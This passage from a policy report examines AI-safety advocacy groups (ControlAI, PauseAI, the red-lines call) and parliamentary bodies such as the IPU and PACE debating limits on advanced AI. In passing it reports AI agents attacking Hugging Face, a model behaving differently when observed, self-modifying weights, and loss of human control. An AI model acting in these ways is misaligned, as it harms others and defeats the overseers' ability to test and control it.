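The vote on Zero Hour's bill looks like a poor result for pledges. Only seven MPs voted against ending the debate, and 519 didn't vote, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to adjourn debate*. So more than 180 of the bill's 191 supporters either didn't vote or voted with the government. In *CAN Bill*, Zero Hour blames the threat of a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs.

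But the vote was an imperfect test of signatories' support, because the bill's sponsor had accepted a deal. Whittome argued in the debate that forcing a vote would lose concessions that supporters could otherwise win. An MP who cared about the bill could therefore have stayed away to protect those concessions. Still, the episode shows that a campaign can't assume its signatories will vote for a bill, especially when the government opposes it and the sponsor is negotiating.

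The People's Pledge is a more encouraging example. In October 2011, seven months after its launch, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips and voted for a referendum on the EU. Many of them would probably have voted that way without the pledge, since opposition to the EU was already widespread among Conservatives and 61% of the public wanted a referendum before the campaign began.

Even a close match between signatures and votes wouldn't show that signing had changed anyone's behaviour. If 90% of signatories and 20% of other MPs voted for a bill, the whole gap could exist because the signatories already agreed with it. To find out whether signing mattered, a researcher would have to compare signatories with non-signatories who had the same party, similar voters and a similar record on the subject. A better test would look at MPs who supported the policy but later had a reason to change their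 minds, such as a promotion to a government post, and check whether those who had signed in public were slower to do so.

### The industry's meetings with ministers

ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, whereas AI companies have concentrated on ministers. lgonza used official records to count ministerial meetings about AI from October 2024 to December 2025. Companies and groups that favour the technology had at least 530, and ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the organisations from outside the industry had 28 between them.

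The imbalance is large, but the exact figures are doubtful. A ratio of 8.7 to one, with 28 meetings for other organisations, implies about 272 meetings in total, yet lgonza gives 314 for DSIT in a table and 350 in a caption. Meetings attended by several kinds of organisation might explain some of the difference. Totals also depend heavily on which meetings are counted. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counts 90 ministerial meetings on any subject with just five large technology companies in the second half of 2024.

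Many of the meetings had little to do with limits on AI. When Peter Kyle was technology secretary, one of his meetings with OpenAI covered AI, digital infrastructure and "the digital transformation of the public sector", according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025). UKTN (2025) reported that officials met Anthropic to discuss using its work in public services. The official records rarely give more detail. A typical entry from DSIT (2025) lists a name, date, organisation and a purpose such as "regular update call", but not what the company asked for or what the official replied.

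The meetings may result from the policy instead of causing it, because a minister who already wants more data centres will also invite the companies that build them. The industry also does not always want the same thing. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, complained that smaller firms were being squeezed out, as Stacey and Milmo (2025) reported in *The Guardian*. Business also dominates access to ministers on other subjects. Treasury ministers met the banks HSBC and Barclays more often than they met all charities, consumer bodies and other public interest groups combined, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025).

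However, a count of meetings can miss a lot of influence. The records leave out companies' contacts with backbench MPs and with ministers' special advisers. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that companies often try to shape how officials think about an issue, for instance by promoting the idea that regulation stifles innovation. An official who accepts that idea can act on it without another meeting. Better evidence of influence would be a draft policy that changed after a company objected, in a way that ministers had not already planned.

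### More informative measures

For a campaign that wants a law, the number of MPs willing to attend on a Friday and vote against their whips would be a more useful measure than the number of signatories. ControlAI could ask its supporters in the Commons to promise to attend for a named bill, then publish how many came. If 100 attended, it could at least force a decision.

A campaign could also report how many supporters stay as its demands get harder, such as how many signatories of ControlAI's statement went on to sign the September letter backing Sobel's bill. It should also report how many remain after an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. Commitments from party leaders, particularly in a manifesto, would be worth more than most individual names because leaders control the whips.

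None of these would show whether the briefings themselves changed anything, but an experiment could. In a parliament of 600 members, a campaign could choose 300 at random to approach in the first year and leave the other 300 until the second. At the end of the first year, it would compare how many in each half had raised the issue in debate or voted for limits on AI. It would have to count the members who refused a meeting among those it approached, because otherwise the result would again reflect who was already sympathetic. If 10% of the members not yet approached raised the issue, the campaign could reliably detect an increase to 20% among those it had approached, but not an increase to 15%.

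ControlAI could test the effect of writing to lawmakers by choosing at random whom to write to first. It's too late for a clean test in Britain, because ControlAI has already written to all the lawmakers there. But its *2025 Impact report* says it plans to establish a presence in all the other G7 countries, and it could run the test in those where it has not yet started. Lawmakers talk to one another, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

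## How do advocacy organisations coordinate across borders?

ControlAI plans to open offices in the rest of the G7, and their staff would all work for the same employer. Other campaigners have chosen looser arrangements. PauseAI is a federation whose national groups share a name and a demand but run most of their own affairs. The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence are texts that their organisers wrote and asked people to sign. The arrangement determines who has the last word when campaigners in two countries disagree.

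| | Federation (PauseAI) | Single organisation (ControlAI) | Shared text (Red Lines call, superintelligence statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the message | A global executive team, through documents that every chapter adopts | The organisation | Whoever drafts the text |
| Who controls the money | The global team controls its own budget and makes small grants; chapters also raise their own | The organisation | The organisers pay for the campaign; signatories keep their own money |
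| What national groups may change | Tactics, partners and extra demands, but not the shared positions | Whatever their managers allow | Nothing in the text, anything outside it |
| How disputes end | The global team can withdraw the name | Managers decide | People refuse to sign, or campaign separately |

ControlAI has the simplest design. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and doesn't organise demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Because it has no national groups, it could ask Canadians for an inspection regime and British MPs for a criminal ban without putting either text to a vote. But a single employee in Germany can't claim to speak for German voters, whose backing a federation is supposed to provide.

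### PauseAI's rules

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. It was mostly a volunteer network for its first two and a half years. A small paid team under Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer, now sets its strategy. PauseAI's federation charter, issued on 26 March 2026, calls for a pause on the most powerful AI systems "until binding international safety standards are in place" (PauseAI, 2026).

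The charter distinguishes local groups from chapters. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's leader or PauseAI's global organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team and consistently uphold PauseAI's standards. It has additional duties beyond those of a local group and gets more support in return.

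Chapters also accept limits on what they can say. Each chapter adopts PauseAI's mission statement, core values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes. Chapters can add to these documents but not contradict them. Local groups refer journalists to their national chapter, which refers important requests to the global communications director.

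PauseAI enforces this through a brand licence that the global organisation can revoke. It has less control over chapters' money. It offers national groups small grants but encourages them to raise their own funds, and the more a chapter raises, the less it has to lose by leaving. PauseAI France already has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, so if it lost the licence it would need a new name but could keep its staff. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, the global team was still taking over the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, which would make leaving harder.

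PauseAI expects national groups to adapt the global strategy to local conditions, and in practice this seems to include changing what they ask for. The German chapter published a statement, signed by 152 professors, that asked the government to support red lines, a weaker demand than a pause.

### Twelve chapters and eight MEPs

Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, which concerned the AI summit in India in February 2026. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries and signed petitions in similar numbers. The campaign showed that the chapters could act together. Da Rui and Fournes call it a successful test of their infrastructure, but they don't claim that any government changed its position.

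That month PauseAI and the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář also hosted a conference at the European Parliament. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the act's code of practice to restrict development above certain levels of capability. PauseAI credits the conference with this suggestion. Another MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes base their case on her reply. They argue that briefings like ControlAI's persuade lawmakers, but that the lawmakers then do nothing because no voter has raised the subject with them.

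An Australian volunteer wrote in a comment on their article that, according to an MP's adviser, no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried about it. Another reader objected that policymakers can act without pressure from constituents, citing the American government's restrictions on Anthropic's models. Fournes conceded that the claim was too strong if applied to every decision. He still thinks a lasting international pause needs a constituency, because a new administration can undo measures that an earlier one imposed overnight.

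The constituency is small so far. A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest, in 2023. A few dozen came to one in London in mid-2025, and about 300 marched there in February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that "hundreds" joined a later march. Other groups draw similar crowds. Before the American and Chinese presidents met that November, the campaign Stop The AI Race announced rallies in about 20 cities, and about 150 people came to the one in San Francisco, according to the Greek news site zougla.gr.

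Recruitment has followed the news more than PauseAI's own campaigns. About 100 people a week were volunteering after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, 681 people volunteered, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a *Guardian* article. Da Rui and Fournes had predicted such surges and argued that an organisation must already exist to make use of them. They may be right, but nobody has yet reported how many of the 681 stayed.

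PauseAI says it did all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. By mid-2026 its leaders estimated that they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million for their growth plan. They had enough money to last until October. PauseAI UK separately reported having enough for about three months at its minimum rate of spending. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) identifies PauseAI's largest single funder as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the American non-profit behind the 2023 open letter that gave PauseAI its name. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". Until they achieve that, FLI's decisions may affect the federation more than those of any chapter.

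### The American organisation with the same name

PauseAI's worst dispute is in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US registered as a Californian non-profit in January 2024, more than two years before the charter. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, writes in *AMA* (2024) that it gained its own tax-exempt status that December and raises its own money.

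The federation has described its relationship with PauseAI US inconsistently. PauseAI's *About Us* lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters, whereas da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Several readers of their article doubted that the public would distinguish between two groups called PauseAI, and thought people would credit or blame both for what either does. One reader accused Elmore of making personal attacks on people who work with AI companies, and said PauseAI had refused to object. A fundraiser for PauseAI US defended her, saying she was confronting people with the organisation's sincere belief that advancing AI is wrong.

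PauseAI has formally distanced itself from PauseAI US, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One contribution there proposes that a funder offer Elmore a deal to hand the name to the international organisation, which suggests that the federation can't simply take it back. The federation can use its licence to control chapters that depend on it, but PauseAI US had its own legal status, donors and staff before the charter existed. A member of Congress who meets PauseAI US is therefore meeting a group the federation doesn't control.

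### Signing a text instead

A shared text avoids most of these problems because signatories don't have to join an organisation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute lists AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, national security staff and actors among the signatories. Few of them would have joined the same organisation, and some are political opponents.

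A reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal pointed out that PauseAI had published a statement similar to FLI's and received far less support. PauseAI's side replied that FLI spent $17 million in 2024, and that some prominent scientists keep their distance from protest groups to protect a reputation for moderation. If the second reason is right, more money won't bring those scientists to PauseAI. PauseAI might do better to send supporters to FLI's text than to compete with it.

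The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is broader and less specific. It names dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but leaves them to decide what those lines should be. Leaving this open helps attract signatures, since people worried about children's safety and people worried about extinction can both sign, but it postpones the argument about what to prohibit.

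The argument began in London in December 2025, when The Future Society, which had helped to launch the call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments and frontier AI companies. They identified seven areas for red lines, from biological weapons to the control of critical infrastructure. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* says the specific lines it lists had notable support but not full consensus.

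One proposed line would ban AI systems from updating their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, while running. Participants objected that AI already helps to improve AI, so any threshold for forbidden self-improvement would be contentious. Several lines would depend on proving what a system had caused or intended, which is difficult because a model may behave differently when observed. Participants also expected governments to claim national security exemptions. They thought a universal line on loss of control would need American and Chinese cooperation, which would be hard to secure.

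As of December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the call asked for, and with weeks left they are almost certain to miss the deadline. The 22 national leaders who called for common standards in September asked UN members only to explore creating an institution. Burnham hopes for his Manchester compact in November 2027. The American and Chinese leaders' agreement to keep military superintelligence under human control resembles a red line, but it covers only one use of AI and two countries. The EU's prohibitions are binding and carry penalties, but they apply only to the EU market.

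The deadline gave governments 15 months to reach an enforceable agreement. That was never likely, since the Council of Europe's much milder AI convention still had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Campaigners often choose an early date to create urgency, and this one may have helped the call get attention at the United Nations. But the organisers can't easily move the date now, because it is part of what people signed. They will have to publish a new text or explain why the old one still matters.

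### What to ask for

The campaigns differ over how much development should stop and when it could restart. Under PauseAI's charter, the pause would end once binding international standards exist. According to its *About Us* page, the pause should last until developers can prove that frontier AI is safe. A treaty with strict testing rules might meet the charter's condition before developers can prove this, and PauseAI's members would then have to decide whether their campaign had succeeded.

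WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU institutions, has the same difficulty, because many people could sign it to support one demand while disagreeing with the rest. It asks for a pause until companies prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and also for a pause until a global treaty is drafted. It also calls for data protection, legal liability for AI companies and human control over important decisions.

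The "binding regulation" demanded in ControlAI's British statement could mean anything from safety tests to a licensing regime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei asks companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate how fast they advance, and calls for global cooperation. This "pacing" is milder than a pause because frontier development would continue, under more scrutiny. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. Campaigners for a pause can cite the essay as evidence that insiders are frightened while rejecting Amodei's remedy, and governments can cite it to argue that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

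Whether these differences matter depends on how lawmakers rank the options. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 20 would vote for a ban, a pause or red lines, another 15 for a pause or red lines, and another 20 for red lines only. A ban would get 20 votes and a pause 35, but a red-lines bill would pass with 55. Campaigners with different demands have helped each other, because those who argued for a ban also won 20 votes for red lines. If the 20 supporters of a ban reject red lines as a distraction, the bill gets 35 votes and fails. Even with their support, it would fail if only six of the other 35 supporters came to see it as the first step to a ban they oppose.

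Da Rui and Fournes think a movement still needs a single demand. They describe the pause as a means they would drop for something better, but argue that nobody can rally people behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Fournes adds that a precise demand is harder to hijack. One reader had relayed the worry that AI companies would take over a popular campaign for regulation and steer it towards rules that protected them from competitors. A company can claim to have met a demand for "responsible AI" by publishing a policy, but it can't claim to have paused while it trains a larger model. However, some sympathetic officials avoid the word "pause", so PauseAI leaves policy organisations to choose the wording used in ministries, and in Germany it works closely with ControlAI.

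Some critics think the argument is about the wrong danger. When FLI published its letter in 2023, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Lawmakers have limited time, so a hearing on extinction may well displace one on automated welfare decisions. However, some measures, such as independent testing and liability, would help both people wrongly refused a benefit and people worried about losing control of AI.

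The London march in February brought the two camps together. PauseAI (2026) lists three partners: PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause; Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of current products; and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Da Rui and Fournes report that participants worried about present harms came to support a pause of their own accord. One attendee disputes this, saying that the organisers had chosen the demand beforehand and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

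The partners could still come into conflict. Pull The Plug asks the government, on its *About Us* page, to carry out whatever a citizens' assembly decides. Critics of strict limits would tell the assembly about the benefits of AI for medical research and economic growth, and it might decide against a pause. Even some of the experts discussing prohibitions in London warned that over-broad rules could deprive children of useful AI and stop them from learning to live with it. A ban on one dangerous ability gives up little, but a pause would delay all the benefits of the next general model, and any treatments it helped produce would come too late for some patients.

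Tactics have divided these groups more sharply than demands. PauseAI says Stop AI's founders left its circle in 2024 because its leaders wouldn't permit illegal direct action. In October 2026 Pull the Plug, which had been PauseAI's partner in February, disrupted a technology industry dinner in London, and Fournes called direct action "extremely counterproductive". He fears that it lets companies portray the whole movement as criminal. After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, reporters took an interest in the suspect's activity on PauseAI's Discord server, although PauseAI rejects violence. A legislator would find it much harder to appear beside people who break the law than beside people who want a stronger one.

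### Who pays, and who is missing

Lawmakers will want to know who funds a campaign, but some groups don't tell them. Pull the Plug's organisers say their backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. That could be a frightened engineer or someone who wants to slow a competitor, and an MP has no way to find out. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a US campaign group that planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, names no donors on its website. The article is hostile, and it repeats a critic's charge that the campaign only pretends to be grassroots. Paying organisers doesn't prove that, since most large movements pay some, but the charge is hard to answer while the donors are secret.

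Countries regulate foreign money in advocacy differently. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who try to influence policy for a foreign principal, such as a government or private organisation, to register with the Justice Department and disclose their payments. If a British campaign paid an American firm to lobby senators for a ban on superintelligence, the firm might have to register. The act exempts many agents of private foreign clients who register as ordinary lobbyists instead, but not if a foreign government is the main beneficiary.

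The British scheme, which began in July 2025, is narrower. Its political tier covers people who act at the direction of a foreign power, meaning a state or its agencies. An American foundation could therefore fund a group that lobbies MPs without either having to register, unless a government was directing the work. Australia's scheme also concentrates on foreign governments and political organisations. So a campaign can comply with the law in both countries without lawmakers knowing who funds it.

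These rules matter for a coalition of lawmakers because friendly governments are the most natural sponsors of an international effort. If a middle power such as Canada paid campaigners to lobby Congress, they would probably have to register as its agents, and opponents would cite the registration. Private funding avoids the foreign-agent label. The safest course for a campaign is to publish the names of its large donors, and the amounts they give, in every country where it works, whether or not the law requires it.

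Full disclosure would still show a movement funded and run mainly from rich countries. PauseAI's *About Us* page names leaders for groups in 13 countries. Two of these, Kenya and Nigeria, are in Africa, and none is in Asia or Latin America. PauseAI's founder, who chairs its board, is Dutch, and the page lists the other two board members as being in the Netherlands. Da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia and say they would build one with more money. ControlAI's plans concern the G7.

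A global ban would need the cooperation of many governments whose citizens have had little part in calling for one. Some may suspect that countries which already have powerful AI want to stop others from getting it, and a campaigner from London is poorly placed to reassure them. New chapters would help only if they could influence what the campaign demands. Under the charter, a chapter in Nairobi could add a call for poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI, but it could not take the position that Kenya would be better off without a pause.

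## What are the standing parliamentary bodies doing about AI?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) already has members in the regions where AI campaigners have few supporters. Its 183 parliaments include China's National People's Congress and legislatures across Africa, Asia and Latin America. The most important absentee is the US Congress, which left in the late 1990s. If campaigners wanted Chinese, Kenyan and Brazilian legislators to discuss the same text on superintelligence, the IPU would be the obvious place to try. But its delegates look for wording that very different parliaments can accept, and each parliament then decides whether to act on it.

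### From a first debate to a declaration

Member parliaments send delegations to the IPU's assemblies, usually held twice a year, where delegates adopt resolutions prepared by committees. The delegates who vote for a resolution are a small share of their own legislature, and many of their colleagues may never read it. Members also form six geopolitical groups. One of these, the mostly European Twelve Plus Group, held a seminar on AI, social media and young people in June 2026, according to the IPU's *AI and social media under scrutiny as lawmakers meet in Warsaw* (2026).

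The IPU took a year to agree on its main text on AI. Delegates began discussing the subject at the October 2023 assembly in Angola, according to papers published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The IPU held workshops for parliamentarians early in 2024, and the assembly in Geneva adopted the resolution unanimously in October 2024. A later IPU summary describes the resolution as favouring parliamentary oversight, transparency in AI development, and rules that balance innovation with safeguards. It also mentions protecting society from algorithmic discrimination.

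At a conference in Malaysia in November 2025, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries issued the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). It asks governments and companies to agree quickly on "the red lines that this technology cannot be allowed to cross". It doesn't name any red lines, and none of its 13 recommendations returns to the subject. The closest is a call for national dialogues on values and "ethical boundaries".

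Six of the 13 recommendations are about parliaments' own readiness, training, sources of expertise, exchanges with one another and AI tools. Others cover codes of conduct for AI in election campaigns, inquiries into gender bias, and gaps in data protection and cybersecurity law, and call for parliaments to create or strengthen bodies that scrutinise AI. One recommendation runs counter to a campaign for limits on AI because it calls for parliaments to hold governments to account for progress on national AI strategies, including efforts to build up an AI industry.

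The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) attributes the call for red lines to MPs. But the declaration was issued on behalf of everyone who attended, including staff who cannot vote in parliament, and it does not bind any of the 65 legislatures.

### Growing attention to loss of control

In April 2026 the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights took up AI again in Istanbul. *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı* (Aydın, 2026) reports that the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner told the session AI models could now reason, correct their own mistakes and make long-term plans. She also complained that industry leaders dominated the debate about regulation. Miki Yamada of Japan wanted to reduce the risks without hindering innovation, and a former Georgian MP spoke about children.

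The committee's motion, the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), asks parliaments to start implementing the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, choose people to take part in exchanges, engage with international negotiations, and build their expertise. It doesn't mention red lines or loss of control, and it is no bolder than the IPU text before it.

The IPU's staff have been more direct. The IPU's AI page calls "potential extinction-level events" a particularly alarming risk. An IPU webinar note on military AI raised the possibility that an arms race would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. In 2026 the IPU published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence: The role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks*, which it describes as a set of practical steps for strengthening democratic accountability, international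 cooperation and public safety.

The brief accompanied the webinar on extreme risks, whose four main concerns included loss of human control. The webinar probably took place between 29 September and 25 October 2026, because the IPU notice recommends an IPU article from the first date and gives the event's time in Central European summer time, which ended on the second. According to the notice, a growing number of people think some uses and capabilities of AI are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It adds that elected representatives should help set the limit of acceptable risk, because that limit depends on what a society is willing to accept.

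Milton Dick, the IPU's president and the speaker of Australia's House of Representatives, was to open the event. The speakers included five current or former legislators:

- Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI
- Brando Benifei, who had also attended PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament
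- Greg McLean, a Canadian MP
- Cynthia Maritza Córdoba Serrano, a former member of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly
- Andrei Baciu, a member of Romania's Chamber of Deputies

The other two speakers came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and AI Safety Connect. Trahan's presence suggests the IPU can bring in American legislators as guests even though Congress isn't a member. But none of the five legislators came from Africa or Asia, and campaigners already have contacts in Washington, Ottawa and Brussels. The IPU would help campaigners more by finding a Chinese, Indian or Nigerian legislator willing to discuss loss of control in public.

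IPU delegates have adopted general texts on AI governance, such as the motion, but the most specific warnings about loss of control come from publications and events that no parliament voted on, such as the webinar. This difference matters for anyone citing the IPU in support of limits. Some delegates do repeat the warnings at home. After the October 2026 assembly, Fiji's minister for women, Sashi Kiran, reported that scientists increasingly feared AI could threaten the future as climate change does, according to FBC News' *AI risks to children raise concern*. She responded by exploring AI literacy programmes for children and parents.

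### Europe's request to consider a moratorium

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which consists of delegations from the parliaments of 46 member states, has gone further. On 24 June, it adopted the resolution *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), which asks states to consider "a moratorium on the development of super AI", along with red lines for certain technologies. The resolution describes super AI as surpassing human abilities and warns that it could "escape human control, with disastrous consequences". The request also applies to observer states, which include the United States, Canada and Japan.

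Because governments need only "consider" a moratorium, they could comply by discussing it once and rejecting it. The resolution also doesn't specify how long the moratorium should last or how anyone would recognise super AI during development. Elsewhere, it calls for governments to remove barriers to innovation and encourage greater tolerance of "controlled risk-taking". Members may have voted for the resolution because of its clauses on deepfakes, media literacy or European computing power, so their votes don't measure support for a moratorium.

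The resolution is based on a report by Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member, also called *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026). Most of the report concerns disinformation, surveillance and bias, and it treats rule by a conscious super AI as a hypothesis. But Bergamini accepts that super AI may be impossible to control and suggests nuclear treaties as one possible model. Just before turning to international efforts, she cites both the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A single clause of the resolution contains softer versions of the demands in both texts. This shows that the campaigns' texts reached the person who drafted the clause, but it doesn't prove that the campaigns caused it.

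Industry also had good access to the committee. Of the six outside witnesses Bergamini lists for the committee's 2025 hearings, four worked for Palantir, Mistral AI or OpenAI. The final resolution still kept the moratorium clause exactly as the committee had drafted it. The companies may have failed to persuade the members, or seen little reason to fight a non-binding request.

PACE can also send a recommendation to the Council of Europe's ministers, who normally reply. It did so on AI and migration in 2025, but this time it adopted only a resolution, so no government has to answer. Even the Council of Europe's own *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026) leaves out the moratorium, though it covers surveillance, bias and false information.

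### Other networks

The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), founded in 1911, connects 180 legislatures, including state and provincial ones. Its AI work is mainly advice and training. In 2023 the CPA and the Organization of American States published a handbook on disinformation, AI and synthetic media. The CPA also helped organise the Kuala Lumpur conference, and *AI policy resources*, a reading list for that event, includes the handbook. In July 2026 it held sessions with the IPU during a week of AI meetings in Geneva. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) reports that many parliaments, particularly in developing countries, lack the expertise to assess AI risks or question those who build the technology.

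A committee that doesn't understand how companies train frontier models can't judge a bill to limit them, and it will probably rely on the companies for explanations. Training legislators is therefore useful, even if it can look timid beside a demand for a ban. But the courses prepare legislators for decisions they may face in several years, whereas campaigners think the important decisions are due now.

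The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a parliamentary group on AI in which legislators exchange views. The group's influence is hard to separate from that of the OECD itself, which works mainly through governments. The OECD's best-known AI text, a 2019 recommendation amended in 2024, came from its council, which is made up of government representatives.

The parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has members from 57 states, including the United States and Russia. The assembly says its 2026 declaration from The Hague contains a resolution on cooperation in AI governance. ASEAN's assembly passes resolutions that follow what its member governments have agreed, so it could help implement a limit on AI but is unlikely to propose one.

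### Has any of this changed a law?

No clear case has emerged of an IPU text on AI changing a national law. The IPU's tracker of parliamentary action on AI does not supply one, although its total has risen quickly. It covered 37 parliaments in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025), 57 countries that November and more than 60 by early 2026. Part of the increase probably reflects work that the IPU had not previously heard about, because it gets its information from parliaments and 20 of them are unlikely to have first taken an interest in AI within five months.

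The total also combines very different activities. The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* includes training programmes for members and staff alongside legislative reviews and inquiries. In *AI is a question of power*, from February 2026, Martin Chungong, then the IPU's secretary general, said over 60 parliaments had taken "some form of action". Two months later the committee in Istanbul called it "significant action", a description that might not suit, for example, a chatbot course for parliamentary clerks.

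The Kuala Lumpur participants asked parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026 and the conference organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. In late 2026 the IPU's AI page listed three latest publications: the extreme-risks brief, a guide on children's rights and a set of case studies. The status report wasn't among them, though the organisers may have published it elsewhere. Even a full set of replies would mostly show which parliaments had taken steps the declaration recommends, not whether the declaration led them to do so.

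Ireland's parliament has a committee devoted to AI, which matches one of the recommendations, but the committee must have been at work well before the Kuala Lumpur conference, because it published its first interim report in December 2025, within weeks of the declaration. Romania is a better candidate for IPU influence, because legislators there have proposed an AI committee and Baciu has spoken at several IPU events. Kenya's parliament produced a report on the conference, and the country also has a 2026 AI bill. Connecting the Romanian proposal or the Kenyan bill to the IPU would require drafting records or a sponsor's account written at the time.

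The IPU has had a more visible effect on how parliaments work internally. At a webinar in May 2026, Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, described efforts to apply the IPU's framework for parliaments' own use of AI, according to the IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026). South Africa's draft national AI policy, however, was withdrawn after a public consultation in which some people pointed out that parts of it had been written with AI.

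PACE's resolution urged states to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. By October, four months later, the EU was still the only party to have ratified it. National procedures often take longer than that, so the resolution may yet have an effect.

### Wide membership or strong wording

| Body | Members | United States | China | Strongest AI wording or main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPU | 183 national parliaments | Not a member | Member | Agreement on unspecified red lines, from a conference it co-organised |
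| PACE | Delegations from 46 states | Observer state of the Council of Europe | No | States should consider a moratorium on super AI |
| CPA | 180 Commonwealth legislatures | No | No | Handbooks, training and joint events |
| OECD parliamentary group | Individual legislators | OECD member | Not an OECD member | Discussion |
| OSCE assembly | Delegations from 57 states | Member | No | A resolution on cooperation in AI governance |

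None of the five bodies has both the American and Chinese legislatures as members. The IPU comes closest to a global forum, but a text that all its members support can only be as strict as the most reluctant member will accept. PACE has fewer governments to satisfy and no Chinese delegation, which may be why it could mention a moratorium.

A mild text that China's delegates accepted might still be useful, because it would give other countries some indication of what Beijing would tolerate. A bolder European text can't provide that information. The delegates' agreement would be little evidence of domestic pressure on Beijing, though, since their legislature doesn't openly oppose the government.

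The IPU could also help ease the suspicion that rich countries want to keep powerful AI for themselves. The Kuala Lumpur participants demanded "an equal voice for the Global South" and rejected the concentration of power in a few hands. A limit negotiated on those terms would be easier to defend in Nairobi than one written in London. But many of these parliaments want more AI as well as safer AI. IPU (2026) reports that speakers at the Geneva meetings praised Jordan's use of AI against water scarcity and discussed how AI could improve health, education and public services. Campaigners for a pause would have to explain what these countries would get in return.

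The IPU's strategy for 2027–2031 will be one sign of whether delegates share the staff's concern about extreme risks. It is now being prepared under Anda Filip, who became secretary general in July 2026, according to BGIPU's *IPU Activities & Conferences*. Campaigners don't need to wait for the strategy, because a legislator in any of PACE's 46 member states can already ask a minister whether the government has considered a moratorium, as the assembly requested, and what it decided.

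## What did earlier coalitions of legislators achieve on war and weapons?

The IPU began as a small campaign with a single demand, that governments settle disputes by *arbitration*, in which both sides accept a third party's ruling, instead of going to war. Legislators have since campaigned against nuclear testing, landmines and nuclear weapons. They started some of these efforts, and in others they mostly supported existing work by governments and campaign groups.

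| | Arbitration | Nuclear testing | Landmines | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
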